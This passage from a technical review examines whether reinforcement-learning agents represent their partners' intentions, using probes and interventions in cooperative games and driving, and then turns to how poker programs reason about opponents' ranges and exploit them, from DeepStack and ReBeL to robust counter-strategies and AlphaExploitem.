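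An agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory. Anything it computes about another agent's destination therefore comes from a single snapshot, which doesn't include which way that agent is moving.

Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents with MADDPG, the algorithm that Sclar and colleagues used, then froze them and recorded 4,000 more episodes. They trained linear probes on the agents' activations to predict, at each of the 25 steps, the landmark where each of the other agents would finish. With standard MADDPG this was too easy, because each agent had developed a favourite landmark. In one run an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using the activations. The main results therefore come from a modified version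 of training that, at the start of every episode, shuffles the order in which the agents appear in one another's observations. This made it harder for an agent to rely on a fixed rule such as "the first partner goes left".

Probes on the first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, and more often later in the episode. Chance is 33%, and probes on the raw observation or on the agent's chosen action did little better than that. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, presumably because that layer is closer to the choice of action and has lost some of the information about the other agents.

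The raw observation contains enough information to determine which landmark is closest to a partner, but a linear probe cannot compute this because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. The first layer represents the answer in a simpler form. It is less clear how much of this is due to training, because Matiisen and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network.

An agent's own destination can also provide information about where its partners will go, and the probes generally predicted it better than the partners' destinations. If all three agents finish at different landmarks, the agent's own destination rules out one landmark for each partner, so a probe that decoded only that destination could predict each partner's correctly half the time. A fairer baseline may therefore be close to 50%. Accuracy is only a little above that at the start of an episode but well above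 it near the end.

### Partners that always go to the same place

Matiisen and colleagues then placed each trained agent with two partners that each went straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving the third free. They called these partners "Sheldons", after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

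| Training method | With co-trained partners | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 31.0 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble of networks for each agent | 60.8 | 29.5 |

Results for standard training varied widely around the 31% average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An agent did very well when the free landmark was the one it preferred most, sometimes better than with its usual partners, and badly when the free landmark was the one it preferred least. Ensembles were meant to expose each agent to more varied partners, but their members still developed preferences, and the gap between the two columns grew.

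Shuffling helped, but the agents still did much worse with new partners than with old ones, even though their success rate fell only from 43% to 40.4%. The two rates are not directly comparable because co-trained partners can fail, while a fixed partner always does its part. Matiisen and colleagues report that an unsuccessful episode with co-trained partners usually had one agent that missed its landmark. If so, the failures in 57% of episodes mean that each agent missed its landmark in about 19% of episodes. With fixed partners, the trained agent missed the only free landmark in about 60% of episodes. Collisions also became ten times as frequent, though partners that head straight for their landmarks may have caused some of them.

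### Why readable intentions can coexist with poor transfer

The results for shuffled agents show that an agent can carry readable information about its partners' destinations and still do badly with new partners. (The larger drop, from 55.2% to 31%, comes from the standard agents, whose probe results are hard to interpret because of their favourite landmarks.)

One reason is that the task requires very little knowledge of the other agents. Matiisen and colleagues point out that an agent only needs to predict whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner will go to which of the others. With standard training, even this is unnecessary because the agents' favourite landmarks almost never overlap. The later layers therefore get little practice at responding when a partner takes the agent's landmark, so the agent might go there even when its first layer represents the landmark as occupied.

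The representation itself may also be wrong for new partners. If the network has in effect learned that agents go to the nearest landmark, it will mispredict a fixed partner that walks past one landmark to reach another. Training the probe on games with familiar partners and testing it on games with fixed partners would distinguish these explanations. If the probe stayed accurate, the problem would be in how the agent uses the information.

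Partners that learn together can become easy to predict. In a 2025 paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues demonstrated this with a game that seems to require a partner model. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and guesses what the other three will choose. The shared reward depends on how many guesses are right, and each agent sees only the last actions of its two neighbours.

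Agents with a memory scored 9.97, close to the best possible. But agents with no memory and no observations still scored 9.23, because they had settled on a convention for what each agent would do and had nothing to find out. Replacing two of the four agents with agents that followed a fixed policy lowered every version's score to between 4.0 and 4.8.

Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from scratch with two partners that repeated a fixed cycle of actions from a random starting point in each episode. A convention was no longer enough, because the agents had to discover where in the cycle each partner was. Networks with a memory learned to do this, those without one did worse, and those without observations failed. The same kind of network that had relied on a convention could therefore learn to infer a partner's behaviour when its training required it.

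### Partners with different abilities in Overcooked

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, created such a requirement in Overcooked. They divided the work into two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner has a separate cooldown for each subtask (the number of steps it must wait between actions), so it may be quick at one and slow at the other. The agent can use an extra action to choose which subtask its partner works on. To choose well, it must learn what the partner is good at, which it can do only by watching.

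The agent is a recurrent network, which updates a memory at each step. It is rewarded for delivering soup and, early in training, also for useful actions such as putting onions in the pot. It is not trained to predict its partner. The agent's own cooldown was set at 2 after trial and error. A faster agent learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn a good policy.

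In five small kitchens, this agent earned more reward than both a version without memory and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at, which suggests that the agent took their abilities into account when assigning subtasks.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed from the memories of three recurrent agents, averaging each agent's memory from the start of the episode to a given step. The first agent had trained with varied partners and could assign subtasks. The second could assign subtasks but had trained with only one partner, and the third had trained with varied partners but could not assign subtasks. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents. It was highest for the agent that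 had trained with varied partners and could assign subtasks, and lowest for the agent that could not assign them.

They conclude that an agent develops a partner model when it can influence what the partner does. The comparison supports this, but the need to distinguish between partners alone can't explain the order of the other two agents. The agent that trained with one partner never had that need, yet its memory revealed more about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent that had met the full range of partners.

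Part of the explanation may be that the probe detects the agent's own past decisions. An agent that assigns subtasks well mostly gives a partner the subtask that partner does faster, so its memory of the assignments also contains information about the partner's speeds. An agent without control over assignments has no such decisions to remember. Comparing these results with a probe trained directly on the record of observations and assignments would show how much the network's memory adds to that record. The results also don't show how reliably this representation develops, because the network for each kitchen came from the best of five training runs.

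### How new the Overcooked partners were

The partners in training had cooldowns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 for each subtask, and those in testing had cooldowns of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. The values 2 and 3 appear in both lists, although Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the test partners as unseen. Of the 25 possible pairs of test cooldowns, four could also occur in training, twelve have one familiar value, and only nine have two new values. All the partners also use the same two networks for their subtasks, so even a partner with two new cooldowns differs from the training partners only in speed. This tests reasonably well whether the agent can estimate speed, but provides little evidence about how it would handle partners that cook in a different way.

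The probe's test was easier than the agent's. For each partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded 20 episodes, trained the probe on 16 and tested it on the other four. Because the same partners appeared in training and testing, the probe may have learned to recognise individual partners rather than their speed. Leaving whole partners out of training, or every partner with a cooldown of 8, would be a better check.

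Another experiment switched the partner halfway through an episode. The first partner was quick with ingredients and slow at serving, and its replacement was the reverse. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving, and soup production recovered after the switch. The agent's memory also came to resemble what it was in episodes spent entirely with a partner like the new one. Half of the agent's training episodes had included a switch at an unpredictable time. A fairly simple rule, such as reassigning the partner when production slows, might produce the same recovery, so the change in memory is the more informative result.

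In the last experiment, the agent observed only its own position, orientation and held item, so it could not see its partner. All partners prepared ingredients, but some acted at random more often than others. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. It could presumably judge a partner by whether it found soup to collect at the pot.

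Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that the blind agent has a model of its partner. Memory and varied training improved scores, but an agent can also do well with varied partners by learning one routine that works acceptably with all of them. Here, too, some test partners may not have been new to the agent. The test included partners that acted randomly 5% and 95% of the time, the same figures the appendix gives as examples of how competent and incompetent partners might behave.

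### Changing what the agent represents

None of these experiments changed an agent's representation of its partner to see whether the agent acted differently. Calvin Cao attempted this in an unreviewed blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026). Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid and have to reach separate goals at the top through three corridors. They are penalised for colliding, and neither knows the other's goal.

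A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would take. Its F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. Cao then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory during play, to mimic a belief that its partner was going there. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions but did not change its behaviour over the rest of the episode. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as large.

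Cao's preferred explanation is geometric. Suppose that two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both track the partner's corridor, but $h_2$ does so with less noise, while the agent's choice depends only on $h_1$. The probe will put most of its weight on $h_2$, and adding its direction will mostly change an activation that the agent doesn't use. More generally, if the choice depends on a weighted sum $v \cdot h$ of the activations, adding $\alpha w$ changes that sum by

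$$v \cdot (h + \alpha w) - v \cdot h = \alpha\, v \cdot w,$$

which is zero when the probe's direction $w$ is at right angles to $v$. A direction that is good for reading information can therefore be useless for changing it. In Cao's network the choice depends on the memory in a more complicated way, but the same problem can arise.

The agent may take its partner into account even though the intervention failed. It may already have committed to a corridor, or it may have corrected the false belief at the next step, when it could see where the partner really was. The successful probe is also ambiguous, because the partner's position by the fifth step may be enough to reveal its corridor, and Cao gives no score for a probe on the raw input.

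Both agents also used the same network weights, which Cao considers a serious confound. Shared weights make the partner unusually easy to predict, as in self-play, so a high score may not carry over to a partner that behaves differently. They do not pass one agent's goal to the other during a game, as the chance-level score at the start confirms.

Cao later added a direction associated with dishes to the memory of a trained Overcooked agent, and the team's score fell by 20 points. Any large disturbance might have caused that drop. A convincing intervention should change the agent's behaviour in a way that fits the new belief, such as making it take the corridor it now expects to be free.

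### Predicting other vehicles

Experiments with simulated driving come closer to this. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two models trained on recorded traffic. Although other drivers are neither teammates nor opponents, a driving agent has to anticipate them in much the same way.

Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes on the networks' activations to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. From these probes' scores they subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input, a control missing from the Overcooked and corridor experiments. The activations gave better predictions than the input, mainly for simple movements such as driving straight.

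In the reinforcement-learning policy and one of the imitation models, the probe's signal became concentrated around the other vehicle only in the last ten steps (one second) before a collision, too late to avoid it. There is less evidence for the reinforcement-learning policy because it rarely crashed. A probe's average accuracy can thus look good even if the prediction fails when it matters most.

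For the intervention, Jeon and colleagues changed an early layer's representation $g_o$ of one other vehicle. They added the probe's direction $w_l^s$ for a chosen future location $l$, averaged over the set $S$ of prediction times:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They used a second probe, on a later layer, to read where the car itself planned to go. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted path into the car's way, to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they corrected a wrong prediction, to see whether the plan would improve.

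The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement-learning policy, and in 36 of 59 and 40 of 64 for the imitation models. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because information about one vehicle affected what the network represented about another. The changes often made sense, such as slowing down or steering away from a predicted conflict.

However, a change in the plan read by the second probe doesn't establish that the agent would drive a different path. In Cao's agent, a small immediate effect disappeared during play. The evidence that correcting a prediction improves the plan is also weakest for the policy trained on reward, because only five of its 58 cases tested a correction. Adding random directions of the same size, as Cao did, would help show how much of the effect depends on the location chosen.

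In a simpler experiment, Jeon and colleagues removed all the other traffic. The policies left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier. A policy may rely on other vehicles without predicting them, for example by using them as a clue to where the road goes.

### Do the usual games require a partner model?

An agent may lack a model of its partners because it could earn its reward in the training game without inferring anything about them. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative benchmarks. (A Dec-POMDP is a formal model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation.) They trained agents together using two standard algorithms, with and without memory, and examined what the resulting policies depended on.

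The table counts the scenarios in which memory significantly raised the reward and the scenarios in which one agent's information helped predict a teammate's action. SMAX is a team combat game. In MaBrax, several agents control different joints of one robot. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information helps |
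|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, revised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 |

The agents' actions depended somewhat on the past in all 37 scenarios, but memory helped in only 16 of them (43%). Similarly, in the probe experiments, information that could be read from a network was not always useful. A network may retain information about earlier events that slightly affects its choices without improving its results.

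The last column is harder to interpret. It rests on an estimate of

$$I(\tau^i_{t-1}, o^i_t\,;\, a^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, o^j_t),$$

the information that agent $i$'s history $\tau^i$ and current observation $o^i$ provide about agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$'s own history and observation provide. But agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history and observation alone. Once both are fully known, nothing that $i$ has seen can improve the prediction, so the exact value should be zero. A positive estimate must then come from approximations, such as a shortened history or too few samples to control fully for what $j$ has seen. The measure does seem to track something about the games, since it rises from one in five scenarios in the original Overcooked to nine in eleven in the version designed to hide information from teammates. It doesn't show that one agent has inferred what another knows.

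In the landmark game, one of the particle environments, agents with a memory earned more reward than agents without one. Matiisen and colleagues' agents had no memory, so they may have missed information that a partner's earlier movements would have provided.

In the original Overcooked, by contrast, memory did not help agents in any of the five kitchens, and it lowered the score in some. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent, however, clearly benefited from memory in similar kitchens. Their agent met partners of different abilities and could decide what those partners did, while the agents in the audit always trained and played with the same partner, whose speed never varied. An Overcooked agent therefore has much more reason to model its partner in Mon-Williams and colleagues' set-up, although the basic game is the same.

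The audit describes what two algorithms learned, and a game may reward learning more than they did. In Hanabi, an agent with memory did not do significantly better than one without, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. An agent trained with a different method might still gain a good deal from remembering what its partner has done.

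## Poker: beliefs about hidden cards and models of particular opponents

In many cooperative benchmarks, agents can earn their reward without inferring anything about one another. Poker gives players more reason to make such inferences, because each player's cards are hidden and every bet is a clue to them. The programs that beat professionals at two-player poker did not model the individual people they faced. They reasoned about which cards an opponent might hold by assuming that the opponent plays well. Other programs do model particular opponents. These programs win more from weak players but can lose badly when the model is wrong.

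### How a range depends on a strategy

A range is a probability distribution over the cards an opponent may hold. Suppose the pot contains 100 chips before the last bet of a hand, and the opponent's range is a strong hand with probability 0.4 and a weak hand with probability 0.6. The opponent always bets 100 chips with a strong hand and sometimes bluffs by betting 100 with a weak one. The player's hand beats only the bluffs. The player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins all the chips.

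If the opponent bluffs with a fraction $b$ of its weak hands, Bayes' rule gives its range after a bet:

$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{0.6\,b}{0.4 + 0.6\,b}.$$

Calling wins 200 chips against a bluff and loses 100 against a strong hand. If the opponent bluffs with a third of their weak hands, a third of all bets are bluffs and calling breaks even, since $\tfrac13 \times 200 - \tfrac23 \times 100 = 0$. If the opponent bluffs with only 5% of their weak hands, about 7% of bets are bluffs and calling loses about 79 chips on average. If the opponent bluffs with every weak hand, calling gains 80 chips on average.

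The pot, the bet and the player's cards are the same in all three cases. The range changes because $b$ does, and $b$ describes the opponent's habits. A program can estimate $b$ from the opponent's past bets, which gives it a model of that opponent, or it can calculate how often a good player would bluff and use that figure against everybody.

### Playing well against an unknown opponent

If the player calls with probability $c$, the opponent's bluff wins the pot of 100 when the player folds and loses 100 when the player calls, so it is worth $100(1-c) - 100c = 100 - 200c$ on average. At $c = \tfrac12$ this is zero, the same as giving up with the weak hand, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. The table shows how much of the pot the player wins on average, including the times when the opponent doesn't bet and the player's better hand wins.

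| Player's response to a bet | Opponent bluffs 5% of weak hands | Bluffs a third | Bluffs all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls half the time | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always folds | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| Always calls | 23 | 40 | 80 |

Calling half the time and bluffing with a third of weak hands are equilibrium strategies, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The player who calls half the time earns 40 against any of these opponents without knowing $b$, but always folding would earn 17 more against the opponent who rarely bluffs.

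In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Players in a poker match take turns going first, so the average value is zero and an equilibrium player can expect at least to break even. Hold'em is far too large to solve by hand, and the leading programs approximate an equilibrium in different ways.

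*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that works out a new strategy before each decision. It uses counterfactual regret minimization, in which two simulated players play each other repeatedly and shift towards actions that would have earned them more, so that their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The calculation derives both players' ranges from the simulated strategies by Bayes' rule. To avoid searching to the end of the hand, the program uses a neural network that takes the two ranges, the pot and the cards on the table and estimates the value of every possible hand. The network was trained on millions of random poker situations, without any human games.

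Between decisions, DeepStack stores its own range but not the opponent's. For each hand the opponent might hold, it also stores an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with that hand. When the opponent bets, DeepStack changes neither its range nor these limits, but it uses the bet in its next calculation.

The example shows why these limits can be enough. Suppose the limits are 150 for a strong hand and 0 for a weak one. A strong hand that bets collects $100 + 100c$, so the first limit requires $c \le \tfrac12$. A bluff is worth $100 - 200c$, so the second requires $c \ge \tfrac12$. Calling half the time is the only strategy that satisfies both, and we can find it without knowing the 0.4 probability of a strong hand.

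Researchers usually measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start the hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and professionals regard 50 as a sizable margin. DeepStack won by 492 over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Its win was statistically significant against ten of the eleven who completed the requested 3,000 hands.

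Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, an opponent with a perfect model of it. Local best response knows the probability of each of DeepStack's actions with each hand, so it can compute DeepStack's exact range. It then looks for the best immediate reply, assuming there will be no more bets. Against three programs from poker competitions, it won more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over four times what they would have lost by always folding. Against DeepStack, it lost more than 350. Local best response looks only one bet ahead, so a cleverer opponent with the same information might still find a weakness.

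Libratus starts from a "blueprint" strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) produced by solving a simplified version of hold'em, as they describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The blueprint is detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones. When play reaches a later round, Libratus solves a finer version of the current situation and uses the blueprint to keep its strategy consistent with the rest of the game. People often bet amounts that the simplified version leaves out, and Libratus then solves a subgame that includes the actual bet, as Carnegie Mellon University explains. A third module adds to the blueprint over time, as Brown and Sandholm describe in *Libratus*. The program responds to what its opponents do, but it solves for equilibrium play instead of the best reply to a particular person. It beat four leading specialists over 120,000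 hands.

### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) took this reliance on assumed strategies further with ReBeL. The paper illustrates the idea with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only a referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how likely it would be to fold, call or raise with every card it could have. The referee then draws an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player has each card.

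This game has no private information. Its state consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a single decision consists of 156 probabilities, three for each possible card. If both players know each other's policies, the game is strategically identical to ordinary poker with hidden cards. ReBeL trains by self-play, where this condition holds because the same program supplies both policies. It learns to estimate the value of these belief states and uses the estimates to search during play.

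A human opponent does not announce a strategy, so the beliefs ReBeL would calculate from its own policies may not match the person's actual range. Brown and colleagues show the danger with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose a program moves second, without seeing the first player's choice, and calculates that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper is then a best response, with an expected gain of 0.0001 points per game. An opponent that knew how the program chooses its moves could play scissors every time and win two points per game.

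Brown and colleagues call this unsafe search. Earlier safe methods added constraints that complicated the search and weakened play in practice, so competitive programs, including DeepStack and Libratus, used unsafe search at least in part. ReBeL instead repeats its training procedure. It runs the solver, picks one of the solver's iterations at random, and calculates beliefs as though every player were following the strategies from that iteration. An individual decision may be far from equilibrium, as always playing rock would be in rock-paper-scissors, but the random choice of iteration makes ReBeL's overall strategy approximately an equilibrium. This holds even without access to the opponent's policy, provided that ReBeL's value estimates are accurate.

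ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a specialist who had done best among Libratus's four opponents, and won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten the four together by 147 thousandths per hand. Both results fit the theory, which guarantees that the program won't lose on average but doesn't predict how much it will win.

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer carries this guarantee. Pluribus nevertheless beat elite players in such games. According to Brown and colleagues, the program looks a limited distance ahead and then lets every simulated player choose among several prepared strategies for the rest of the hand, so it does not depend on one prediction of how opponents will continue. These strategies come from the program's own training and represent a range of possible play rather than the style of a particular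 opponent. In Diplomacy, where players also need to cooperate, researchers use how people play to constrain the search for an equilibrium.

### The cost of a wrong model

An equilibrium player gives up the extra 17 chips in the example. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, examined what happens when a program tries to win them. They worked with limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded about five million hands against a simple player that called and raised equally often. They counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation, then calculated a best response to these frequencies in a simplified version of the game. Where they had no observations, they assumed the program would call.

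The results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. PsOpti4 was a fairly strong program, while A60 and A80 were failed experiments with large weaknesses. The last column is an average over the seven programs and an approximate equilibrium player.

| Player | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
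| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −129 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 | −148 |
| Robust response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 9 | 43 |
| Robust response to A60 | −17 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Robust response to A80 | −7 | 22 | 293 | 46 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 36 | 93 | 41 | 56 |

A best response won a lot of money from the program it was designed to beat but usually lost to the others. Even A60, a very weak program, beat every best response that Johanson and colleagues had designed for other programs. The model of A60 was accurate, but relying on it against a different opponent didn't help and lost money.

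The robust responses come from a method called restricted Nash response. The player assumes that, with probability $p$, the opponent will follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise the opponent may play any strategy, including the one that hurts the player most. The player doesn't know which case applies and solves this altered game for an equilibrium. The result is ordinary equilibrium play at $p = 0$ and a best response to the model at $p = 1$.

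Take the opponent modelled as bluffing with 5% of weak hands. If it is free to do so, it can bluff with all of them, so the highest overall rate of bluffing is

$$0.05\,p + (1 - p) = 1 - 0.95\,p.$$

This stays above one third as long as $p$ is below about 0.70, and the player should then keep calling half the time. With more confidence in the model, it should always fold. Johanson and colleagues use 75% as an illustration, which is high enough for the player to always fold in this example. The change is abrupt here because the player makes only one decision. In hold'em the strategy changes more gradually, and they found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the model greatly reduced the possible losses.

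A strategy's exploitability is how far its result against the worst possible opponent falls short of the value of the game. In the example, always folding has an exploitability of 40. Safe exploitation means earning as much as possible against the model while keeping exploitability within a limit. Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response does this for a limit that depends on $p$. They chose $p$ so that each response in the table had an exploitability of about 100. They calculated this figure in a simplified game, and it may differ in full hold'em.

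Robust responses also perform better when the model is slightly wrong. Two of the seven programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their solver had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The robust response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, and the robust response to S1239 won 111.

Yet a robust response is not clearly better than equilibrium play when the opponent is unknown. Across all seven, the robust responses' averages in the last column range from 43 to 78, compared with 56 for the approximate equilibrium. Most of the benefit depends on matching the response to the opponent, so a program still has to find out whom it is facing.

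### Choosing from prepared responses

Johanson and colleagues combined four responses in one player, which favoured whichever had earned the most so far while still trying the others. In matches of 1,000 hands, they tested it against the four programs the responses were built to counter and two others, BluffBot and Monash, that other developers had built independently. Against these two, the player earned more than the approximate equilibrium when it used robust responses, but did poorly when it used ordinary best responses. The version with ordinary best responses had a good average against the original four programs entirely because of its results against A80.

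Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, developed this into a player for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. A detailed model of an opponent in limit hold'em would need action probabilities for a vast number of situations, and even a long match reveals only a few of them. Their agent instead has a portfolio of prepared responses and estimates how much each would earn against the current opponent. With four responses, its model of the opponent is a list of four numbers. Bard and colleagues call this implicit modelling because the agent never estimates the opponent's action probabilities. (The term has nothing to do with implicit models in a network's activations.)

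They prepared the responses from records of 13 programs in the 2010 competition, each with at least 8.4 million hands in which all the cards were known. They used a method that Johanson and Bowling introduced in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. It assigns a separate level of trust to each situation, which rises with the number of observations there, instead of using one probability $p$ for a whole hand. It also produces a "mimic", a strategy that imitates the recorded program where data are plentiful and plays defensively where they are scarce.

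More responses are not always better, because the agent needs time to tell them apart. Bard and colleagues therefore limited their portfolio to four. They added one response at a time, each time choosing the one that would most increase winnings against the mimics if the agent always knew which response to use.

During a match, the agent follows a weighted mixture of the four responses and gives more weight to those that seem to earn more. Each hand provides evidence about all four, because the agent can use the opponent's observed moves to calculate what each response would have won with other cards the agent might have held. This removes much of the luck of the deal from the comparison. Every response keeps a weight of at least 2%.

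Against mimics of all 13 programs, the small portfolio won 293 per hand, a single robust response to pooled data won 275, and an approximate equilibrium won 174. The pooled response does not adapt during a match, yet it achieved about 85% of the portfolio's gain over equilibrium play. Most of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from exploiting weaknesses common among poker programs. The other 18 or so per hand came from having separate responses and choosing between them during the match.

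The more demanding test used the programs from the 2011 competition as opponents. The small portfolio won 317 per hand, well ahead of the 277 won by Calamari, the original winner. A large portfolio, with a response for nearly every 2010 program, won 290, which was not significantly better than Calamari's score. The responses came from the previous year's data, so the opponents were new to the agent. However, four of the 17, including Slumbot and LittleRock, shared names with 2010 programs and may have been later versions of them.

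### AlphaExploitem: reading an opponent's earlier hands

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) replaces the prepared responses with a network that learns from reward how to use an opponent's past hands. It adds a transformer to AlphaHoldem, a poker agent trained by self-play that plays each hand without using earlier ones. The transformer first turns the actions and revealed cards of each completed hand into one vector, then combines these vectors into a summary of the session. The policy uses this summary together with the output of separate parts of the network that process the current hand.

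As in the basic DRON, the part of the network that handles the opponent's behaviour trains only on reward. What the agent learns about opponents depends heavily on whom it meets in training, and Murgoci and colleagues drew its opponents from three pools:

- A league of strong versions of the agent, in which a new version replaces the lowest-rated one if it achieves a higher rating.
- Hand-made weak players with fixed habits, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time in Leduc, a "calling station" that always calls, and a player that almost always folds.
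- A buffer of earlier versions of the agent. These also have access to past hands, so unlike the hand-made players they can adapt.

The tests of AlphaExploitem used two small games. Kuhn poker has three cards and a single round of betting. Leduc has six cards, two rounds and one shared card. Against the weak players from training, AlphaExploitem earned about 1.0 big blinds per hand in Leduc, compared with 0.5 for a version trained only in the league and without past hands. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03.

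The two versions also trained against different opponents. A fairer comparison used a third version, which trained against all of AlphaExploitem's opponents but lacked the history transformer. AlphaExploitem did better than this version too, so exposure to weak players doesn't explain its whole advantage.

Murgoci and colleagues then hid the past hands from the trained agent and left its weights unchanged. The table compares the results with equilibrium play and with the most that a player with perfect knowledge of the opponent could earn, averaged over each pool. (The paper gives some of these figures in chips and others in big blinds, but compares them directly.)

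| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | Agent without past hands | Agent with past hands | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, held out | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, held out | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without past hands, the agent earns about half as much in Leduc and less than a third as much in Kuhn poker, which is good evidence that it uses them. Removing past hands is also a less artificial test than replacing Petran and Edelkamp's heat map with zeros, because an agent has no past hands at the start of any session and should know how to play without them. The test doesn't show what the agent learns from the history. Giving it a different opponent's history would test whether it adopts the strategy that suits that opponent.

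Equilibrium play is a more informative baseline than the league-trained version, particularly in Kuhn poker, where that version earned less than an equilibrium player would have. Murgoci and colleagues write that, in Leduc, the agent without past hands earned noticeably more than equilibrium play against both training and held-out opponents. Their figures support this for the training opponents, but against held-out opponents the agent earned slightly less than equilibrium play.

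### New opponents and safety

The agent adapted to held-out opponents, which it had not met in training, but less well than to familiar ones. In Leduc, it collected about 62% of the winnings available beyond equilibrium play from familiar opponents and 45% from held-out ones. In Kuhn poker, these shares were 92% and 37%. The agent earned slightly more in total from held-out opponents in Leduc than from familiar ones, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it learned general features of playing styles, but the held-out opponents were also easier to exploit.

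The paper describes the twelve held-out players in Leduc as new combinations or variations of styles from training. One is a softer maniac that raises 75% of the time, and another raises 60% of the time. Others are less familiar, such as a player that usually bets after failing to make a pair but just checks or calls when it has one. All follow fixed probability tables written by the same designers, so none learns from the agent's play. A human opponent, or a program written by another group, would be a harder test.

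Every 50 hands, one of the seven held-out Kuhn players switches between playing as a maniac and always folding. The paper gives 0.33 as the most anyone could earn from it, but a player that noticed each switch could in principle earn 0.625, the average of the maximums against the two behaviours. The 37% for held-out Kuhn opponents is therefore probably too high.

Murgoci and colleagues also tested whether learning to exploit weak players had made the agent vulnerable. Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, it was losing only a little by the end of training. This is reassuring about its basic play but doesn't establish that it is safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to punish mistakes and many mistakes lose nothing against it. In the bluffing example, always folding, always calling and calling half the time all earn 40 against an equilibrium opponent, but always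 folding earns nothing against one that bluffs with every weak hand.

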